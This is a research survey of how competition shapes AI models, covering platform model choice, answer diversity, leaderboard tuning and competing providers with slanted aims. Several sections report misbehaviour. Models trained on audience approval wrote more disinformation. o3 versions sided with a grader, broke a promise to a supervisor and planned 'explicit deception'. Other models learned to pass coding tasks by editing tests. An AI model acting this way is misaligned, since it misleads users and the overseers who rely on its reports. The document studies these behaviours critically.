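Before model 3 arrives, the two platforms choose different models. The platform with model 1 wins group A and earns 0.45. It would earn only about 0.41 if it switched to model 2 and split all the users with the other platform. It keeps model 1 despite the model's poor average because model 1 is the best model for one large group. If model 2 were better for both groups, both platforms would choose it, even if the gap between the averages stayed the same.

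When model 3 arrives, the platform with model 1 switches to it and earns 0.455. The other platform was earning 0.40 from group B with model 2, but it can earn 0.42 if both platforms offer model 3 and split all the users, so it switches too. Group A gains 0.01, group B loses 0.03, and the average score users get falls from 0.85 to 0.84. If the second platform had kept model 2, the average would have risen to 0.855. The numbers are made up and the loss is small, so the example proves only that a better model can make users worse off on average.

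Wei and colleagues also state that all platforms choose the same model if the largest group of users is big enough. Their threshold for its share of users is 1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ), where ρ is the model's lead in that group and Γ is the largest difference between models in any other group. If ρ and Γ are equal, the threshold is two thirds. But the majority has to be larger when there are more platforms, and the formula leaves out the number of platforms, so it cannot be right in general. Suppose ten platforms all use a model that scores 0.9 with 70% of users and 0.8 with the rest, and a second model scores 0.8 with the 70% and 0.9 with the rest. The largest group is above the two-thirds threshold, and each platform earns 0.087, but a platform that switched to the second model would win the other 30% of users and earn 0.27.

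Wei and colleagues turned one image generator into five models that specialize in different CIFAR-10 categories, and simulated six groups of users. Adding platforms improved the scores users got, though never to the best possible level. With four models and three platforms, the platforms fell into a cycle. They also found that new models increased diversity only if they differed enough from existing ones. But they mainly measured diversity by how evenly users divide among platforms, so three platforms with the same model would count as perfectly diverse. This result is therefore weak evidence of how alike the answers are.

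Wei and colleagues then trained new models to win users from existing ones. One method adds a term to the training objective that rewards high scores from users the new model has a good chance of winning. The resulting model replaced the best existing one and raised the scores users got, but it produced a narrower range of images. Another method keeps the objective the same but adds more training data of the kind those users like. That model only came close to the best existing one, and users' scores fell. Training a model to win users can therefore help or harm them, depending on how it changes the platforms' choices.

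### Whether a language model can work out its best position

None of these results requires the predictor to understand the game, because a company or a training process can make the adjustments. A language model that chose its answers strategically on its own would have to work out what its rivals are likely to do.

In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, eight problems based on Hotelling's model with prices. GPT-5.2 graded the 720 answers from 0 to 10, and a human checked 180 of the grades and agreed with 176. Without special prompting, the two models averaged 6.25 and 6.55.

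These averages combine scores from very different tasks. The models scored 9.4 and 9.6 on a problem where they were told how prices change with travel costs and had to find prices and profits at new values. They scored only 2.5 and 4.6 on the problem most like a location game, where they had to work out where a newcomer should open and whether the existing firm could have kept it out by choosing a different location.

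In three problems, the models had to infer hidden facts from market data. GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 30% of its answers and applied it correctly in none. GPT-5-mini identified it in 37% and applied it correctly in 19%. When told to state the principles and then make predictions before deciding, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.31 points higher across all eight problems, but GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.40 points lower. Both models did worse when told to argue against their own conclusions.

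The test shows that a model can learn the theory without being able to apply it. But much stronger models now exist, and neither model tested faced a live rival or had to choose a position with prices fixed. Singh's results therefore leave open whether current models could find their best position in a contest for selection.

In other experiments, models compete live over prices or quantities, and they do not always play the standard equilibrium. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that some groups of pricing agents charged close to the monopoly price, while others ended up at the single-round equilibrium. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models tended to cooperate when they could, whether sharing a network or choosing how much to produce, though the results depended on the prompt and the model. The same models might behave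 differently in a location game, because two competitors for a fixed number of users cannot both gain by competing less, as rivals in these games can.

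## People who compete with the help of the same AI tools

Two shop owners who ask the same chatbot for a slogan may well get the same one, and a slogan is worth less when the shop next door also uses it. Each owner therefore has a reason to pass over the chatbot's first suggestion. Raghavan's *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (October 2026 version) analyzes how much variety this produces. The competitors are producers, who choose how to use an AI tool and sometimes which one to use.

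### Two answers from one tool

Each producer in the game gives one answer from a list. Answer k has a value dₖ, which a producer earns in full if no rival gives the same answer. If C producers give it, each earns

payoff = dₖ / C^γ

The exponent γ sets the penalty for repetition. When γ is 0, there is no penalty, and when it is 1, producers with the same answer split its value equally. As γ grows without limit, only unique answers earn anything, as in Scattergories, a party game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter.

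The tool ranks the possible answers. The producer chooses how often to give each one, but can never give a lower-ranked answer more often than a higher-ranked one. Producers can therefore make their answers more or less spread out, but cannot change the ranking. This assumption is based on the view that prompts and settings affect a tool's ranking much less than the choice of tool does.

The assumption makes a tool's mistakes harmful. Suppose a tool ranks three answers whose values are 1, 0 and 1. A producer who wants to give the third answer must give the second at least as often, so each of the two is effectively worth only one half.

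Now take two answers worth 3 and 2, which the tool ranks in that order, and let γ be 1. A producer with no rivals always gives the first and earns 3. If two producers both did this, each would earn 1.5, while the second answer would bring in 2. Both therefore give the second answer some of the time. If each gives the first with probability p, the two answers must earn the same on average:

3 · (1 − p/2) = 2 · (1 − (1 − p)/2)

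The left side is the value of the first answer, minus the half that a producer loses whenever the rival also gives that answer. The right side is the same for the second answer. The solution is p = 4/5, and each producer earns 1.8.

The two producers would earn more if their answers varied more. Together they earn the total value of the answers that at least one of them gives. If both use the same probability, this total is highest at p = 3/5, where each earns 1.9. But the first answer then earns 2.1 on average and the second only 1.6, so each producer would go back to giving the first more often. A producer who joins a rival on the popular answer takes half its value from the rival and adds nothing to the total, but has no reason to care about the rival's loss.

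In a location game where 60% of users want the first answer and 40% want the second, two competitors would both give the first, because every user accepts the nearest answer on offer. In Raghavan's game, users who want the second answer buy nothing if nobody offers it. Two producers who both give the first answer get 30% of the total value each, so either would do better by switching to the second and getting 40%. Competitors who give the same answer share its users in both games, so the variety in this example depends on customers refusing a second-best answer.

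This difference matters less as competitors are added. When there are two answers and γ = 1, the equilibrium for n producers in this game is the same as the mixed equilibrium for n + 1 competitors in the location game.

### More rivals and harsher penalties

Raghavan proved that when all producers use the same tool and the same probabilities, having more producers or a higher γ leads to more variety. Here, "more variety" means that the combined share of the k most common answers does not increase for any k.

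A third theorem states that producers never choose more variety than would be best for society, which Raghavan measures by the demand that producers meet. When γ is 1 or less, this is the same as their total earnings. When γ is higher, it is the total value of the answers that at least one producer gives. That can be more than producers earn, because competition between identical answers drives down their prices. In the example with values 3 and 2 and γ at 1, the probabilities are:

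| Producers | Probability of the first answer in equilibrium | Probability that meets the most demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

In large groups, the equilibrium probabilities approach the ratio of the answers' values, 3 to 2, much as many competitors in location games match demand. The probabilities that are best for the group approach one half each, because with many producers someone almost always gives each answer, and the group can only reduce the small chance that no one gives one of them.

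With two producers, raising γ to 2 lowers the probability of the first answer from 0.80 to 0.67. When only unique answers count, the probability falls to 0.60, which is also the level that meets the most demand. If γ is below about 0.58, the penalty has no effect. Both producers give the first answer every time, because sharing it still earns more than the 2 they would get from giving the second answer alone.

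Even with too little variety, producers in any equilibrium meet at least half of the demand that they could meet at best. The share can be close to half. For example, if γ is 1 and 100 producers choose among one answer worth 1 and thousands worth 0.01 each, it is an equilibrium for everyone to give the first answer, because each earns 0.01 and nobody would gain by switching. If 99 of them each gave a different one of the other answers, the total demand met would nearly double.

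That guarantee covers only the demand of paying customers. Raghavan notes that variety can benefit people who never pay for it, such as AI developers who train on public writing. Producers have no reason to consider those benefits, so the real shortfall may be larger.

### When a worse tool is worth more

A second tool can help producers avoid the order that the first one imposes. Suppose the first tool ranks the answer worth 3 above the answer worth 2, and the second tool reverses them. One producer can use the second tool to give the answer worth 2 every time, while the other keeps giving the answer worth 3. They earn 2 and 3, and neither gains by changing.

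A tool's quality for a single user is therefore a poor predictor of how many people will use it. In an example based on Raghavan's proof, one answer is worth 1, two are worth 0.95 each, and thousands of others are worth nothing. Tool A ranks the best answer first but puts the other two good ones at the bottom. Tool B ranks those two at the top and the best answer last. A producer without rivals prefers tool A, because they earn 1 with it instead of 0.95.

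When there are three producers and γ is 1, only one uses tool A, even though it looks better on a benchmark. The other two use tool B and choose at random between its two good answers, which earns each of them 0.71 on average. If one of them switched to tool A, that producer would have to share the best answer and would earn only 0.50.

If a tool ranks every answer in order of value, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone uses it. A tool that doesn't rank answers this way will lose some users to a suitable rival once there are enough producers. A developer may therefore do better by offering something existing tools lack, such as an unusual visual style, than by trying to please the average user.

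### Testing the predictions with Scattergories

Raghavan tested whether real language models create these incentives, using 25 combinations of a letter and a category, such as a fish that starts with B or a crime that starts with M. Six small open models supplied the answers: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Nemotron Mini 4B and Phi 3.5 Mini. A seventh model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judged whether each answer was valid.

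At first, players could choose only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's words are. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers but also more mistakes, such as "sandal" when the letter was not S. Raghavan collected 2,000 answers for each model, temperature and combination, and used them to calculate what up to 15 players would earn.

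The results mostly matched the theorems. When there was an equilibrium in which all players used the same temperature, that temperature rose with the number of players and with the penalty for repetition, and it was generally no higher than the temperature that was best for society. Earnings at the two temperatures differed little. Some cases had no such equilibrium, for example four players using Phi.

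Competition changes the ranking of the models. A lone player does best with Llama 3.1, which gives a valid answer 92% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 68% for Phi. With enough players, or a harsh enough penalty for matching answers, Phi earns more. Ten players who all use Llama at temperature zero give the same answer, so each earns 0.092 when γ is 1. A player whose answers were valid 30% of the time, but never the same as a rival's, would earn more than three times as much.

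Llama can also produce varied answers at high temperatures, but much of the variety is in its wrong answers. Phi and Gemma make more mistakes on their first choice but have more valid alternatives. Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive training on human preferences may have concentrated its probability on one good answer per question. Comparing these models with their versions from before that training would test this, but the paper does not include such a comparison.

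When players could also choose between Llama 3.1 and Phi, a clear majority chose Phi in the larger games. Even Llama 3.2, which earned less than Llama 3.1 at every level of competition, attracted some players. With enough players, both models in every pair had users.

This is good evidence that a model's accuracy on single answers can mislead a producer with many rivals. It is weaker evidence of how producers behave, because no person or model chose a strategy. The calculation also counts "swordfish" and "sword fish" as different answers, which makes the answers look somewhat more varied than they are.

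### Whether a different prompt can replace a different model

If producers could reorder a tool's answers by changing the prompt, they would have less need for different tools. Raghavan tested whether prompts have this effect in Scattergories, using the original prompt and ten others. Five commercial chatbots each wrote two of the ten, one by rewriting the original and one from scratch. Using all 11 prompts at three temperatures gave 33 settings for each of the six models.

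To compare two settings, Raghavan measured how much probability would have to move between answers for both settings to rank the answers in the same order. These distances were noticeably smaller between settings of the same model than between different models. Raghavan then used a standard clustering program to sort the settings into six groups based on these distances, and the groups matched the six models exactly.

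Three more prompts were strategic. One asked for a valid answer that other players were less likely to choose, and gave Comoros as an example of a country starting with C. This prompt moved the rankings further from the original prompt's, but the program still grouped every setting with the right model.

The assumption is therefore roughly right for these models, but not exactly, because the distances within a model were not zero. The test may also understate the effect prompts can have, because it kept only valid answers that appeared at least 10 times among 9,900 for each combination, and a player with many rivals is looking for rarer ones. These were also small models from 2024. Larger, newer models follow complicated instructions better, so a producer who supplies a detailed brief or personal material could probably change their order more.

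In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) studied 12 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave each model ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and repeated each prompt 100 times. Some prompts only changed the wording or added typing errors, while others told the model to avoid generic ideas or act as a highly creative person. An automated system scored the ideas for originality.

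| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeating the same prompt on the same model | 11% | 34% |

Prompts therefore mattered almost as much as models for originality, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that prompting changes little. But Haase and colleagues measured originality scores, while Raghavan measured the order of particular answers. A prompt can make every user's ideas more original and still lead them all to the same idea. The assumption probably needs loosening for current models, but we can't tell by how much from originality scores alone.

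### Images, where the closest one wins

Two slogans or images can be similar without being identical, but the main theorems only cover answers that either match or don't, as in Scattergories. Raghavan therefore ran a second experiment that is a location game in the usual sense. A user has a particular app icon in mind and gives producers only a description of it. Each producer chooses a model and makes one image with it, and the producer whose image is closest to the real icon wins the user.

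The experiment used 30 icons and four image generators, each of which made 25 images for every description. DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people, measured the distances. CogView4 had the smallest average distance, at 0.413, and PixArt-Sigma had the largest, at 0.462.

As the number of producers rose from 2 to 20, they spread across more of the generators and their images became more varied. The best arrangement for users had even more variety, though the winning images in equilibrium were almost as close to the icons as those in the best arrangement. With seven producers, there was no pure equilibrium.

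Some of this depends on how one measures similarity. With another program, LPIPS, FLUX.1-dev came closest on average, and no producer in equilibrium chose CogView4, the best generator by the first measure. The general pattern of more variety with more competition held under both measures, but with only 30 icons and two measures, the market shares of particular generators mean little.

Producers in this experiment could not change their prompts or edit the images. In real work they can do both, and they can also ask for several versions and keep the one that seems least likely to resemble a rival's. Raghavan leaves open how much variety this selection would add.

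### People paid to be original

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials with people instead of modeled players. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories. In the second, 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group wrote alone, and the other half had to use GPT-5 Mini at least once.

The researchers also varied the reward. They told half the writers that they were competing with thousands of others and should stand out, and only the most original entries earned a bonus. The other writers had to meet a standard of quality, and everyone who met it earned a bonus. Repeating what others wrote could therefore reduce a writer's chance of a bonus only in the first group.

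Jo and Raghavan compared the texts with seven embedding models, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. In the camera study, writers with AI produced more varied pitches when they were rewarded for originality, according to six of the seven models. In the smaller story study, most of the differences were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant. Even when rewarded for originality, writers with AI produced less varied texts than people who wrote without AI.

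That agrees with the game's main prediction, but the writers varied their work in a way the game leaves out. Most of them asked the AI for a full draft, and those drafts were very similar. Much of the variety seems to have come from the writers' own changes. In the camera study, the typical writer rewarded for originality took 67% of their three-word phrases from the AI, compared with 87% for those rewarded for quality. The writers rewarded for originality put barely any more effort into prompts. In the story study, writers rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time on prompts, without a matching gain in variety.

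This fits the assumption that prompting does little to change a tool's order. But it weakens the conclusion that producers need different tools, because a person can depart from the tool's answers altogether. This takes effort, and the more original texts scored somewhat lower on technical quality. Among writers with AI, however, originality was still associated with more variety when Jo and Raghavan compared texts with the same quality score.

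The instructions told one group to be original, which real customers rarely do, so the trials do not show that people learn on their own that repetition puts them at a disadvantage. Only one group was in a contest, so the penalty for repetition was also not the only difference between the groups. The trials are therefore better evidence that people can respond to incentives to avoid repetition than that markets will provide those incentives.

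### Where repetition costs nothing

Job applicants face a penalty like the one in the game. Recruiters have complained that AI-written résumés all look the same, and an applicant who resembles everyone else is easy to pass over. Teachers usually face no such penalty, because a homework problem is just as useful if a teacher at another school assigns it too. Raghavan therefore expects teachers who use the same tool to set similar problems. Teachers do face a penalty if some of them publish their solutions online, because students elsewhere can then copy the answers.

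AI developers who compete on a leaderboard are more like the teachers. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Each wants to raise its average chance of beating a rival in a head-to-head comparison, minus what it spends. Having strengths similar to a rival's does not in itself hurt a developer.

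If all developers turn investment into capabilities in the same way, and returns diminish fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same model. Developers can end up building different models when they are good at different things. In one example, each of two developers is four times as effective as its rival in one capability, and each invests only in its own strength. But in another example, two developers with very different methods end up with nearly the same balance of capabilities, because both can do well in the category that counts for 65% of the result.

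Raman and colleagues studied data from Arena and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They found that developers improved most in the categories where they trailed, but kept some of their particular strengths. The top of the rankings also became more crowded, while usage spread over more developers. Variety can therefore last even when repetition isn't penalized, because developers do different things well. It could disappear if they all learned the same methods.

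How a leaderboard compares models can create or remove the penalty. Suppose nine chatbots give nearly the same answers, which 60% of users prefer, and a tenth gives different answers, which the other 40% prefer. When users compare two answers at a time, the tenth chatbot loses to each of the others by 60% to 40% and comes last. If users picked one of all ten answers, the nine would split their supporters and get under 7% each, while the tenth would get 40% and come first. Raghavan proposes trying a version of Arena that shows more than two answers at a time to see whether the ranking changes.

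## Whether competing for approval makes models deceive, and whether rivals correct it

Users who cannot check an answer may choose a false one that sounds good as readily as a true one. El and Zou tested what models learn when an audience's choices are their only feedback.

### Learning from an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each picked one message. One training method used only the message most characters preferred. Another, called text feedback, also taught the model to predict the characters' comments. El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful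 to their source.

Each trained model then competed with its untrained version on 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages of both for harm. With text feedback, the results included:

| Model and task | Win rate against untrained version | Type of harm | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
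| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 23% to 25% for Llama and from 27% to 30% for Qwen. Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media rose slightly but stayed below 2%.

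The paper's summary reports these changes as percentages of the starting rate, which makes them look larger. Qwen's disinformation on social media, for example, rose by 188.6%. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two results come from different training methods. In the model with that sales gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% with text feedback, or about three more pitches in a thousand.

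Even that increase may be noise. GPT-4o graded the messages three times. In two of the gradings, it found misrepresentation in 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training, so the whole difference comes from the other grading. Qwen's increase on social media is much better supported, because the rate was below 1.8% before training and above 4.6% after it in all three gradings.

The measure is crude because GPT-4o counted any figure missing from the source as disinformation. It would therefore include correct figures from the model's memory and miss false claims without numbers. In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that a bombing killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post puts the number at 80.

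The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

To see whether real people shared the simulated audience's tastes, the researchers showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to 38 people. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The paper treats all 925 choices as independent, which overstates the precision, because each person made about 25 of them. The participants did not judge whether the pitches were true.

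Most of the rise in Llama's win rate in sales must have come from something other than misrepresentation. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the rate would have risen by only about 0.3 points, but it rose by 5.9. By the same calculation, invented figures explain at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained on social media. Dishonesty looks more like a side effect of trying to appeal to the audience than the main way to win.

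The experiment shows how selection by an audience changes one model, but it does not show an equilibrium between rivals. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model, and the trained model's only opponent was the version from before training, which could not adapt. If two sellers both used the trained model, each would presumably win half the customers again, and the customers would read slightly more false claims than before. But a real rival could point out a false claim, and a real customer could return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication. They also note that AI agents may soon do people's shopping, in which case a simulated audience would closely resemble the real one.

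### Tuning models for public votes

Real people already choose between models on Arena, known in 2025 as Chatbot Arena or LMArena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of its comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some providers tested several anonymous versions of a model and published only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 versions this way and Meta tested 27. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

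Choosing the best of several scores helps even if all the versions are identical. Suppose luck in the voting typically moves a score up or down by 10 points. The best of 27 identical models will appear about 20 points better than it is. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. On Arena's scale, that 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes.

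The size of the advantage is disputed. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but elsewhere gives about 50 points for twenty. Arena replied that such numbers depend entirely on how much the versions are assumed to differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that even this disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within the margin of error.

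Arena's estimate covers only luck. If voters really prefer one version, the provider keeps that advantage no matter how many new votes come in. Arena considers this good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But this is also the process El and Zou simulated, with real people as the audience, and it rewards whatever voters like, whether or not it is accurate.

Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 500 Arena prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B, and preferred that version's answers 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data made the model much better at winning these comparisons without making it more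 knowledgeable. Some of the gain may still be real skill, since MMLU does not test how well a model writes or codes. Arena objected that the judge was a model and that the result is weak evidence of how people would vote.

Llama 4 is the best-known case of tuning for votes. In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick and cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which the public could not download. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the released model, which ranked 32nd a week after the announcement, according to The Decoder (2025).

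heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had labeled its entry as experimental. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder reported. He said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

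Here, people at Meta were deceptive about which model had earned the score. The episode shows that tuning a model for votes can greatly raise its rank, but we cannot tell from the ranks whether the tuned version's answers were less truthful.

Arena has since changed its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a provider that wants a score before a model's full release must confirm in writing that it will release the tested model. Arena also marks scores from anonymous tests as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. These rules address scores inflated by luck and models substituted after testing, but providers may still test several versions and release the one voters like best.

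### Siding with the grader

Neither El and Zou's training nor Arena's votes require a model to know that anyone is judging it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies models that may know they are being judged and act on it. It uses four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that rewarded high scores from a grader and included no safety training.

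A model that wants to help its users and one that wants to please its grader behave the same way when users and grader want the same thing. The researchers therefore gave the models false beliefs that set the two apart. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred, for example, single quotation marks in code, while users preferred double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure of whose side the model takes is

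gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model's answers favor the grader. The documents have to cover both the grader's and the users' preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might answer as if users shared them.

Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict was between two of those other parties, the gap between them changed much less. Later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at learning from documents. The paper compares odds instead of rates so that changes are still visible when a choice is already very common or very rare.

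The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, their preferences were reversed. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
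|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated its lying. In spatial terms, the late version moved to whatever position it believed the grader rewarded. In one transcript, it planned to make the promise and then break it, and called this "explicit deception". A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, produced similar results.

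Rewarding a model for cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained two open models on coding tasks where they learned to pass by editing the tests. The average gap on a simple choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

This is strong evidence that a model's honesty can depend on what it expects a judge to reward, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The versions of o3 were not the one that OpenAI released, and training on invented documents may have changed them in other ways. The grader also scored each answer separately, so no model had to beat a rival. The study therefore shows a general danger of training for a judge's approval, which also applies to contests between models.

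### Providers with opposite slants

If users can choose among several models, a provider may win users from a slanted rival by being honest. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* examines when this is enough to protect the user. In its setup, a user must choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts. AI providers know more, but each has its own preferences about what she does. Each provider commits to a model. In the version closest to a subscription market, the user tries all the models, then uses only the one that would serve her best on average.

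The paper gives the example of a doctor whose AI models come from drug companies. Drug A is right for half of her patients and drug B for the other half. She cannot tell which drug a patient needs, but the models can. Provider A gets 1 point when a patient receives the right drug and 2 points when the doctor prescribes drug A. Provider B has the same preferences, but with drug B. Each provider therefore prefers that the doctor prescribe its own drug, even when the other drug is right for the patient.

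At first, provider A's model recommends drug A to everyone who needs it and to half of those who need B. Provider B's model has the opposite slant. The average payoffs per patient are:

| Model the doctor uses | Patients who get the right drug | Provider A's payoff | Provider B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A's slanted model | 75% | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Provider B's slanted model | 75% | 1.25 | 2.25 |
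| An accurate model from either provider | 100% | 2 | 2 |

If the doctor uses provider A's model, provider B can offer an accurate one. The doctor switches to it, and provider B's payoff rises from 1.25 to 2. Provider A cannot win her back with a slanted model.

The same argument rules out any equilibrium in which the doctor is sometimes wrong. She always prescribes one of the two drugs, so the providers' payoffs add up to 2 plus twice her accuracy. If she is sometimes wrong, the total is below 4 and at least one provider gets less than 2. That provider would gain by offering an accurate model. So in equilibrium, the doctor does as well as she would with a provider that cared only about her patients.

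The general condition is that some mixture of the providers' aims matches the user's:

w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c ≈ u(a, y), for every action a and state of the world y

Here u is the user's payoff, U₁ to Uₖ are the payoffs of the k providers, the weights w cannot be negative, and c is a constant. In the example, both weights are one half and c is −1. The two slants then cancel, because one provider's gain from a prescription is the other's loss. A closer match brings the user closer to the best possible result.

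The paper also covers users who talk to all the models before deciding. The guarantee then also requires that a perfectly aligned model could teach the user which action is best. A related result covers users who report their views truthfully and who usually, but not always, choose the action that looks best.

### Providers with the same slant

The protection fails if both providers profit from drug A, because any mixture of their aims still favors that drug. If both models are right for 75% of patients, each provider gets 2.25, whichever model the doctor uses. Offering an accurate model would reduce that to 2, so neither does. If both models recommend drug A to nearly everyone, each provider gets almost 2.5, and the doctor is right only about half the time, roughly as often as she would be without AI. A third provider with the same interest would not help her.

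The result changes if providers also want to be chosen. Suppose a provider gains 0.2 if the doctor chooses its model, and providers with equally good models split this evenly. Two providers with nearly useless models then get about 2.6 each. If one of them offered a model that was right for 52% of patients, it would get 2.48 from the prescriptions and the full 0.2, or 2.68 in total. Its rival would respond with a slightly better model, and they would keep outdoing each other until both models were accurate.

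For this to work, the doctor must notice the difference between 50% and 52%. That would take thousands of patients, and she would have to learn each time whether the drug had been right. A shared slant can therefore persist where users cannot easily check the results, even if providers compete hard for those users. The chance to check results is also the main difference from El and Zou's experiment, in which the audience saw two pitches and never tried the product.

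How often providers' slants cancel is an empirical question. The researchers argue that if each provider aims at the user's interests and errs at random, a mixture of many providers will probably come close to those interests. To test this, they had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and up to 100 rewordings of it to represent providers. The best mixture of rewordings matched the user's judgments much better than the best single rewording did. A similar test on film ratings, with average human ratings representing the user, gave the same result.

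This supports the argument about random errors, but the evidence comes from rewordings of one prompt rather than from providers with commercial interests. Real providers may share errors because they all want users to spend more time with their products, or because they train their models on votes from people with similar tastes, and adding more providers does not average out shared errors.

### Many users and personalized models

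A provider with many users may want to help some of them and hinder others. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to this case. It compares personalized models, which can treat each user differently (such as a chatbot that remembers its users), with anonymous models, which follow the same rule for everyone (such as a model that anyone can download).

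Suppose two rival firms must each choose between two projects, and their own guesses are right half the time. Provider 1 gains 1 point when firm 1 chooses well and loses 2 when firm 2 does. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the firms swapped. If neither provider offers useful advice, each gets an average payoff of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A provider that offered an accurate anonymous model would help both firms and get 1 − 2 = −1. Offering nothing useful is therefore an equilibrium for the two providers, and it leaves both firms guessing.

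With personalization, provider 1 can advise firm 1 alone, which raises provider 1's payoff from −0.5 to 0. Provider 2 does the same for firm 2. Both firms then choose well. Competition forces the providers to help their users even though both providers end up at −1, worse off than if neither had given advice.

Collina and colleagues prove this more generally under two conditions. Each provider's payoff must be a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and for each user some mixture of the providers' parts must match that user's interests. With personalized models, every user then does about as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider that uses only information all the real providers share. The guarantee therefore does not cover facts that only one provider knows.

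Anonymous models need a stronger condition to give a similar guarantee. Some providers' aims must be mixtures of what users want, with no weight against any user, and the proof also makes assumptions about the conversations. Provider 1 in the example fails this condition because it wants firm 2 to choose badly. Personalization also protects existing users when a new user's interests conflict with the providers' aims, whereas with anonymous models one new user can make the others worse off.

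The researchers tested both conditions on OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of models matched the groups well, and adding models improved the match, although some groups remained harder to match. Errors were about 40% larger for the stronger condition. But a language model's survey answers don't reliably show what its provider wants users to do, so the test is better evidence that models express varied opinions than that their providers' interests cancel out.

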